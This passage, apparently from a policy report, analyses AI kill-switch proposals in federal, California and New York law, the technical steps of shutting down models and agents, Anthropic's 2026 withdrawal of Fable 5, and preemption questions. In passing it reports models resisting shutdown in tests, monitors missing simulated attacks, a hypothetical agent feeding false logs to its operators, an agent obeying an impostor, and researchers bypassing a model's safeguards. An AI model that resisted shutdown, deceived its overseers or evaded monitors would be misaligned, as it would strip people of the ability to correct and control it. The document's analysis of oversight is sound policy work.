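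SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have imposed the duty without letting an official order a shutdown, so that decision would normally have stayed with the developer. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over serious harm, according to Silicon UK's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill*. A first violation could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, called the bill modest compared with liability rules in other industries because it targeted mass casualties or damage of about $500 million or more.

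Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, according to PYMNTS's *California Governor Blocks AI Safety Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach*. His objection was more to the bill's coverage than to its kill switch, and it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also covers only the largest models but has no shutdown requirement.

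### Newsom's 2026 recommendations

Newsom's order of September 18 reopened the question but required nothing of AI companies. California's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. One of them was Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Joe Biden. Newsom presented its recommendations on November 18. They would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

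The developer would have to act first. Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that the state would step in only in exceptional cases where the company could not or would not contain a grave danger. Companies would work with their cloud providers on procedures to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

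California would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The federal trigger depends on past events, but this one covers future threats, so California might be able to act against Cedar before an attack, using the company's own test results as evidence. Cedar would argue that a model's ability to help a murderer does not make a murder imminent, and a court might agree.

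An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order when the immediate danger was over. The emergency services office would then investigate the incident. These limits would protect a company more than the federal draft, which requires proportionality but does not require DHS to withdraw an order.

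The recommendations cover much more than shutdowns. They would shorten California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). That would be shorter than New York's deadline. The recommendations would also require independent safety testing and let the state limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI.

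None of this is binding. California legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Newsom will leave office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law."

| | Federal AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations, 2026 | California SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must be able to shut its model down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
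| Officials can order a shutdown | Yes, DHS | Yes, the state | No |
| Who would have to comply | Companies earning $500 million or more from systems that cost over $100 million in computing | Large developers of advanced models | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train |
| What would justify an order | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Not applicable |
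| Penalty | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | Depends on future legislation | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | Not binding | Vetoed |

### New York's own bills

The TERMINATOR Act's name is poor evidence that the bill would create a kill switch. Clark reported on the day of Hochul's press conference that the new bill would build on the RAISE Act "in several significant ways". In his summary, he discussed the bill separately from her remark about kill switches and did not say it included a shutdown requirement or power.

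As World Journal described them, neither of Gounardes's two bills contains a shutdown provision. His bill for yearly independent reviews would let an outside reviewer check whether Cedar's safeguards were as weak as its own tests suggested. The reviewer could not force Cedar to take the chatbot down, but publishing a bad result might embarrass the company into doing so.

His other bill, on minimum standards for safety frameworks, could lead to a kill switch indirectly. If the state could set those standards, it might require every framework to include a tested shutdown procedure. Developers must follow their frameworks, so this would oblige them to have a kill switch without a separate law. The bill would not give DIGIT the power to order a shutdown, but the attorney general could seek penalties from a company that ignored its own procedure.

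New York's two-year legislative term expires at the end of 2026, so Gounardes will have to reintroduce both bills in January for the legislature to consider them. The new session will also be the first realistic chance for a bill from Hochul.

If Hochul wanted the state to control the kill switch, she would have to decide which office should use it. DIGIT will receive the incident reports, and its parent department, DFS, has some experience with emergency shutdowns, having closed Signature Bank in March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. But DFS had examined that bank for years and could see its accounts. DIGIT has no comparable right to inspect an AI developer, and without one it would have to decide on a shutdown largely from what the developer had told it.

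### What supporters and critics say

Lieu mainly argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, so the government needs clear authority to stop a system that behaves dangerously. In an August interview, which his office reposted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization. Moran was more cautious, saying that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control what they build.

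Lieu also pointed to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mandiner, he complained that the Commerce Department had to make awkward use of an export law to delay the models' release because of their hacking abilities. This is good evidence that officials lack a suitable law for blocking a dangerous model. It is weaker support for Lieu's bill, because the shutdown power in his draft would not cover an unreleased model that has not caused an incident.

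Several advocacy groups, including ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The companies that would have to obey an order have been less direct. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft said in 2024 that SB 1047 would restrict innovation, but they were objecting to the bill's whole package of rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in June 2026 that the company wanted more government involvement and the ability to use the brake as well as ease off the accelerator. After Newsom released his recommendations, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed progress on issues such as independent evaluation. Neither statement endorses letting officials shut down Anthropic's models.

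Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes a mandatory federal switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's models had followed their testers' directions and found security flaws along the way. He thought the government was very unlikely to be able to use the law quickly against such an intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. He also feared that companies would settle for the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

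His point about speed is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes, but some dangers last for weeks. If criminals were repeatedly using Cedar's chatbot to plan attacks and Cedar refused to act, a slow order would still be better than none. The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss, because an official could threaten a company with a shutdown for political reasons. Court review would help, though less so under the federal draft, where the model would normally stay off while the company appealed. A legal minimum need not prevent companies from competing on safety, because if the law required a company to be able to shut down its model within an hour, the company could still advertise that it can do so in a minute.

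Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The federal draft answers all three questions, though its list of incidents leaves out cases like Cedar's. California's recommendations also offer answers, but legislators would have to turn terms such as "imminent" into tests that officials could apply quickly. Hochul has yet to say even whether the switch should belong to the companies or the state.

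## How an AI shutdown requirement would work and where it could fail

The developer's engineers would carry out most of a shutdown, whoever held the kill switch, because they control the computers that run the model. If the model exists only in data centers, turning it off is fairly straightforward, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). It still takes several steps, and skipping one can leave the danger in place.

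### The steps of a shutdown

Suppose Cedar, the hypothetical company with the dangerous chatbot, also sells AI agents that run on the same model, and some of those agents start breaking into hospital networks.

Cedar first has to notice that a model is doing something dangerous. OpenAI rebuilt its alarm system after the Hugging Face breach. An AI monitor now reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models reached Hugging Face. But monitors can miss many attacks. When Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, 20 of them were missed in all ten tests and only eight were caught in all ten.

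Someone then has to decide how to respond to the alarm. OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule for an emergency, because staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the agent. If Cedar's staff instead had to confirm that the alarm was real before pausing the activity, the break-ins could continue until morning while they debated.

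Next, Cedar has to cut off its customers by closing the website, the app and the paid connection through which other companies' software uses the model. Closing only the website would leave most of the agents working.

Stopping the agents takes more work because an agent is a model plus a program. The model only produces text, such as a request to send an email, and the program carries out the request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that if a developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the developer shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Cedar should therefore also cancel the passwords and digital keys that let its agents into other systems, though none of these steps will recall an email already sent or reverse a payment already made.

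Cedar's employees could still be using the model, so the company also has to halt internal use. Halting internal use was the step that mattered in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the models itself. OpenAI partly took this step in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. According to Perez, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

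Finally, Cedar has to secure the weights. Deleting them would destroy evidence that investigators need, but if many employees could still access them, someone could restart the model. Cedar should instead lock down every copy and save the activity logs. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so none of the controls for these steps should depend on the model's cooperation.

### From throttling to stopping all computation

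A full shutdown is the most drastic of several measures.

| Measure | What Cedar would do | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limit how many requests customers can make | Everything, but more slowly |
| Suspending one capability | Block questions about biology, for example | The rest of the chatbot |
| Withdrawing the model | Stop it from answering anyone | Cedar's other models |
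| Stopping all computation | Switch off the servers | Nothing on those servers |

Throttling helps against attacks that depend on volume, such as sending a million fraudulent emails, but does little to stop someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen. Suspending a capability would work better in that case, but it relies on a filter to recognize dangerous requests, which users can sometimes trick.

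Each part of the system allows narrow and broad measures. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) give the example of disconnecting a single chip or an entire data center. They suggest that before issuing an order, officials ask where the incident is coming from, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls it, and how to verify that it worked.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a data center. Data centers have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. A sudden power cut could also corrupt the logs.

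Colgan and colleagues worry about a fairly mundane case. A midsize firm licenses a model, adapts it into an agent for hacking work and runs it on rented servers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and feeds the firm false logs, so its staff see nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent, so a kill switch at the developer's headquarters would be useless, and officials would need an order against the firm or the data center.

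*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" much more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting advanced AI development worldwide. New York could contribute little to that beyond rules for companies that do business in the state.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A kill switch can be practical for an AI model whose developer still controls access to it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all its users within a day of the government's demand. Most experts are more pessimistic and consider AI kill switches impractical, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), partly because AI runs in many data centers with backup systems.

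Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity specialists. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A written order came at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

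The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. This is a practical argument for requiring developers to build and test limited controls in advance, since a company without them may have to cut off all users.

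Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, more than 18 days after users lost it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the outage, developers found automated work frozen halfway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* noted that users in the United Kingdom had lost access without warning because of a foreign government's decision. Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the damage.

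The public evidence suggests that the withdrawal was a response to what was largely a false alarm. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

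Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by suspending one narrow capability. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which is a real drawback but a small one compared with losing the whole model.

### Where a New York order would have less effect

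If New York passed a law letting a state official order AI shutdowns, the official would have the most power over a developer that does business in the state and runs its model only on its own servers. Four complications would weaken that power.

**Several hosts.** Developers often sell their models through cloud companies. Fable 5 was available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as well as Anthropic's own, and Anthropic restored its own services first. In a shutdown, every host has to turn the model off. If one doesn't, its customers can keep using the model. New York could order the big cloud companies to stop offering Cedar's model, since they all do business in the state, but only if the law covered hosts as well as developers.

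That would be unusual. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none in force that provided for a halt at the level of servers, chips or power supply. Voluntary cooperation can work, as it did when security firms and internet companies worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. But nobody could compel the group's members to act. Perez proposes a shutdown plan, agreed before a model's release, that binds every company whose help the shutdown would require.

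**Systems outside New York.** The state's legal authority would be strongest if it ordered Cedar to stop serving people in New York. Cedar could block them by their internet addresses, which is easier than checking nationality, though some users would disguise their location. But the block would not protect New Yorkers from an attack launched elsewhere. A criminal in another state could still use Cedar's agents, running on servers in Virginia, against a hospital in Albany.

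To prevent that, New York would have to order Cedar to stop the agents wherever they were running. A court can often require a company under its authority to act outside the state. But Cedar would have a much stronger legal objection if the order also cut off chatbot customers in Texas. If the developer were a foreign company with no business in New York, the state would probably have to ask federal or foreign authorities for help.

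**Published weights.** If Cedar had posted its weights online, New York could order it to take down the file and order hosts within the state's reach to stop offering it, but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Any effective control over such a model has to come before its weights are released.

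In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that advanced AI chips should run only with valid authorization. In principle, this could stop a downloaded model from running on a machine that needs such chips. But the countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to make sure every chip contained the mechanism, and New York could not arrange that alone.

**Stolen copies.** A thief will ignore an order, and Cedar has no control over the thief's machines. Investigators would have to find the copy, perhaps by tracing its internet address. The search could be slow, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the copy could be in a small, inconspicuous data center. If the copy was in New York, the state could seek a court order against the operator. Otherwise, the state would need help from officials where the copy was located.

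Sometimes nobody will be able to regain control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which recovery would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing beforehand in resilience, which means reducing what an AI could attack. A state is well placed to do this. New York could not switch off a stolen model in another country, but it could require its hospitals and utilities to keep critical equipment off the internet.

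### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose a hospital uses Cedar's agents to update patients' medication lists, and the model goes offline at 10 p.m. on a Friday. Nurses can update the lists by hand, but first they have to find out which ones the agents had finished. A city office that uses the same model to process benefit claims would face a backlog on Monday. Small organizations would probably suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on a single model, as ITPro reported.

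False alarms could be common even with a good monitor. If Cedar's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in every 100,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day. If each one took the whole model offline for 30 minutes, one after another, they would add up to 50 hours of downtime a day, so the model would never run. If each one paused only the suspicious task, 100 customers would each wait half an hour.

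This is the main argument for a staged shutdown. Cedar could pause one task, then one customer's account, then one capability, and withdraw the model only if those measures failed. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells a product, Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. Stages also give work in progress a chance to reach a safe stopping point. Chemical plants shut down in a fixed order for a similar reason, since an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a leak. But stages take time, so Cedar would need permission to skip them during a fast attack.

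A fallback model can keep basic services running, as Opus 4.8 did for requests that Fable 5's new filter blocked. The fallback must be unaffected by the emergency. If attackers had taken over Cedar's servers, an older Cedar model on the same servers would not help, and the hospital would need another supplier or a paper procedure. The hospital should also test the substitute beforehand, because a different model might misread its medication lists.

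Rehearsals would show whether any of this works. Perez describes a case involving a much simpler switch, the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, an escalator at a subway station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and for more than 20 minutes riders walked past without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case cannot prove the campaign made the difference, but it is a good reason to have Cedar's night staff practice a shutdown.

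### Who should decide

The developer can act fastest and knows the most about its model, but it also has the most to lose from a shutdown. An outage as long as Fable 5's could cost Cedar around $100 million in revenue if the chatbot were its only product. An executive facing that loss might wait for more evidence than the public would want.

A regulator does not lose revenue when a model goes offline, but it usually has less information than the developer and may have political motives. In June, one person familiar with the government's order told Axios that it had created a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would now be afraid to cross the White House. The order did not describe the security concern in any detail, which made the concern hard for Anthropic to answer and for outsiders to judge.

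Even so, some opponents of the June order accept that governments need this kind of power. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought the case against Fable 5 was baseless but would still let the White House demand a takedown for a good reason, and would give it some deference in an emergency.

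A judge is the least likely of the three to abuse the power. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but few could tell at such short notice whether an agent's logs showed a real attack. Colgan and colleagues still see the courts as the realistic way to get a shutdown if private companies refuse to act, because officials' other powers are so uncertain.

The best arrangement would probably use all three in turn. Cedar would have to act first. If it refused, a regulator could order a shutdown for a few days, and a judge would have to approve any extension. Perez proposes similar limits for orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure providers. Each order would have to give its reasons, expire unless officials show again that it is necessary, and state what must happen before service resumes. Under these limits, the government would have had to defend its case against Fable 5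 within days. A cautious judge might still have extended the order, but Anthropic would have seen the evidence.

Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80 percent of them nothing stopped the system. For most kinds of harm, when a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was usually what was missing. Among highly autonomous systems, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Those 35 cases are a small sample drawn from reported incidents, but they suggest that for AI agents a power to order shutdowns would achieve little without a duty to build the controls.

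### The switch as a target

A shutdown system gives attackers a new target. A foreign government that could forge an order from New York might take a model away from thousands of hospitals at once, without breaking into any of them. Hackers have attacked safety systems before. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. AI agents can also obey impostors. Perez cites one that deleted its own files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

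The reply is that any company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 without new equipment. A shutdown law would mainly add a new way to order a shutdown, and companies can protect that channel. Cedar could require two employees to approve a shutdown after calling the state back on a number they already had. The shutdown system should also be separate from the model and unable to copy or change the weights, so that an intruder could cause an outage but couldn't steal the model.

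These checks take time, and OpenAI's goal is to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic. An attacker could then trigger a shutdown by faking the signs of an emergency, without having to deceive a person. Cedar could reduce that risk by letting the automatic system pause only individual agents and having its staff decide whether to withdraw a whole model. But if an attack spread faster than the staff could respond, that precaution would make the damage worse.

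## New York's law and the federal government

At the September 21 press conference, Hochul called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". She complained that Republican leaders in Congress had "left town early", according to WRFA. A White House official replied by email that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. "The most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy," the official wrote, according to Spangler.

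Hochul has a good argument for not waiting for the federal government. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risks from AI, and Trump had called worst-case scenarios a "hoax". If a model sold in Brooklyn escapes its developer's control, New York's hospitals and police will have to deal with the consequences, whether or not Congress has acted. The state reasonably wants to know which companies run such models and when something goes wrong.

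The White House also has a serious argument for federal preemption. A frontier model is usually one product for the whole country, so a developer may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. People in Texas would then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. State proposals are multiplying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The RAISE Act covers catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad federal preemption, thinks the federal government should handle those risks, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

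The patchwork argument is fairly weak against the RAISE Act as written. Much of the act matches California's law, and start-ups with little revenue are exempt from its heaviest duties. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflicting rules when he pointed to online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. AI developers don't face that conflict between New York and California, because a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident also meets California's 15-day deadline. The argument is much stronger against a kill switch, because if one state ordered a model offline everywhere, the other 49 would lose it too.

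The word "abdication" also leaves out some federal action. The government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June. Soon after Hochul spoke, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But unlike New York's law, none of these steps created a general legal duty to report incidents.

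### Trump's executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Until Congress passes such a framework, the order tells federal officials to act against state laws in several ways:

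- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state laws.
- Commerce must deny some broadband money to states with those laws, and other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
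- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Trump's executive order cannot repeal or suspend the RAISE Act. Under the Constitution, federal law can override state law, but an executive order does not do so on its own, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation, where Congress passed a statute barring states from regulating fares and routes. A developer that refused to register in January could not use the order as a defense.

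The order can still cost a state broadband funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for high-speed internet in places that lack it. The federal government allotted New York about $665 million from the program in 2023. New York could lose only its "non-deployment" funds, the money left after it has paid for its networks, and only if Commerce identified its law as onerous. The evaluation was due on March 11, 2026, the day the RAISE Act's rewrite passed its second chamber. To publish on time, Commerce would have had to evaluate the older, stricter text or anticipate the new one.

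Grants could put more pressure on New York. The order directs agencies to consider whether they may require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. If New York accepted a three-year grant on those terms, the RAISE Act would remain law, but Attorney General Letitia James could not enforce it for three years. The state could refuse the terms. It could also challenge them in court, because Congress controls federal spending and agencies need its permission to attach new conditions. The order accordingly limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows.

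The order also lists subjects that the White House's proposed law should leave to the states, including child safety, state governments' own use of AI, and most rules on data centers. Frontier model safety is not on the list. Because most data center rules are, Trump's advisers would probably leave Hochul's data center moratorium alone, although it slows the industry's expansion more than the RAISE Act does.

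### What the task force has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that her memo allowed it to sue on the grounds that a state law was illegal, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, or was overridden by existing federal regulations.

The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law in April, when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and health care, and Colorado replaced it in May, before any court had ruled. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's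 ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images.

Neither is a frontier AI law. News coverage through early December 2026 includes no report of a federal suit against New York, California or any other state over such a law.

The administration has had more success opposing a Utah bill by letter. HB 286, which Fiefia sponsored, had the same computing and revenue thresholds as the RAISE Act and would have required public safety plans and incident reports. In February the White House told a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary four months later and plans to bring the bill back. A similar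 letter would probably achieve less in Albany, where Democrats control the legislature and Hochul can gain votes by defying Trump.

Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged her task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force under a memo of October 13, and the new body took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The old group's only job was to challenge state laws. The memo concentrates on foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The new task force also coordinates the department's civil cases, so lawsuits against states remain possible, but they are now a small part of a much broader assignment.

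A developer could sue New York without waiting for the Justice Department. xAI is an obvious candidate because it has already sued California, Colorado and Minnesota.

### Does existing federal law override the act?

Congress can preempt, or override, a state law by saying so in a statute. A court can also find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal law or because Congress meant to leave no room for state rules on the subject. All three kinds of preemption depend on a federal law, and Congress has not passed one on the safety of frontier models, so preemption is a poor argument against registration or reporting for now.

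The administration has tried to find a basis in older laws for overriding state AI laws. On July 1, 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement that its existing powers would override a law like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC's theory would hardly affect New York even if it were correct, because the executive order directs it at laws that change what a model tells its users, and the RAISE Act does not regulate a chatbot's answers.

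An FCC standard would come closer to displacing New York's registration rule, because it would deal with reporting and disclosure. But the FCC regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting. To regulate AI models, it would have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, and a court might well rule that they don't give it that power. Even if the standard were upheld, registration could survive, since a developer can follow a federal reporting rule and still give New York a list of its owners.

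A shutdown order could also interfere with the federal government's own operations, which a state generally cannot control. If the Defense Department were using the model behind Cedar's chatbot, New York could not simply turn off the department's access. A kill switch law would need an exception for federal users, and Cedar would need a way to cut off everyone else.

### Limits on burdening interstate commerce

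The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long held that this also limits what states can do. Courts usually strike down a state law that favors local businesses over outsiders, but they normally uphold one that treats everyone alike unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Lawyers call this comparison the *Pike* test, after a 1970 Supreme Court case.

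xAI made both a *Pike* claim and a broader claim against Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). It argued that the law reached outside the state because it applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident. A similar claim against New York would face a difficult precedent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the animals. A state rule is not invalid just because companies elsewhere must change what they do to sell there.

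The registration requirement should easily survive a legal challenge, because California and New York companies file the same form and it takes little work. The supervisory fee is less certain to survive. If DFS based each developer's share on worldwide revenue, a large developer with one engineer in Albany could pay far more than a smaller rival with millions of users in the state. The large developer could argue that New York was charging it for business done elsewhere. DFS would reply that it was only recovering the cost of supervision, but dividing that cost equally would be easier to defend.

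The act's exemption for New York universities may be its weakest point here. If a Massachusetts university had to register a research model while a New York university with an identical model did not, the Massachusetts university could argue that the act openly favored local institutions, and it might win. The rest of the law would probably survive, because under the New York State Senate text, courts must confine any ruling to the invalid part.

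Incident reporting reaches further than registration. If a developer's model is available in New York, the developer must report a critical safety incident involving that model even if the incident happens in Nevada. The burden is still small, since the developer only has to send a short form, and a failure in Nevada could reveal a danger to New York residents.

A shutdown order would be much harder to defend if it applied nationwide. The pork decision concerned sales inside California, so it would do little to help New York defend an order that stopped Cedar from serving customers in Texas. Such an order would also be a far heavier burden than filing a form. New York would have a better chance if it limited the order to users in the state, or could show that only a complete shutdown would stop an attack on New Yorkers.

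### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts more readily uphold laws that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product, a standard from a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. In 2009, the federal appeals court that covers New York applied that standard to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts.

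The names, addresses and owners in a disclosure statement are facts that companies routinely give governments. Critical safety incident reports are also mostly factual, though the developer must use some judgment to explain why an event meets the legal definition. The reports are confidential, and the developer doesn't have to tell its customers anything.

The published frameworks and transparency reports are more vulnerable. They require large developers to write publicly about catastrophic risk, and people disagree strongly about how serious that risk is. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that New York is likewise making it take part in a political debate.

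New York would answer that the RAISE Act does not dictate a viewpoint. Cedar can write that it considers the danger of a biological attack remote, as long as the statement is not materially false or misleading. The state could also cite xAI's challenge to California's law on disclosing AI training data. According to Jenner & Block, a federal trial court refused to block that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. The ruling is encouraging for New York but doesn't settle much, because it came early in the case and concerned a different law.

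The executive order directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and Manatt says the task force was considering California's frontier law. If California lost a First Amendment case over that law, New York's similar rules on frameworks and transparency reports would also be at serious risk of being struck down, but registration could continue.

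A shutdown order would raise a different free-speech question, because it would stop communication instead of requiring it. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output, but Cedar's users could claim their own right to receive information. If New York stopped Cedar's agents because they were breaking into hospital networks, it would be regulating conduct, and a court would probably be sympathetic. If the state took down the whole chatbot because of its answers about pathogens, Cedar could call this censorship of millions of lawful conversations. An order that blocked only the dangerous answers would be much easier to defend.

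### If the federal government writes its own reporting rule

Section 1422 already allows DIGIT to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent or stricter, even one in a guidance document. The standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not itself have to require reports to New York.

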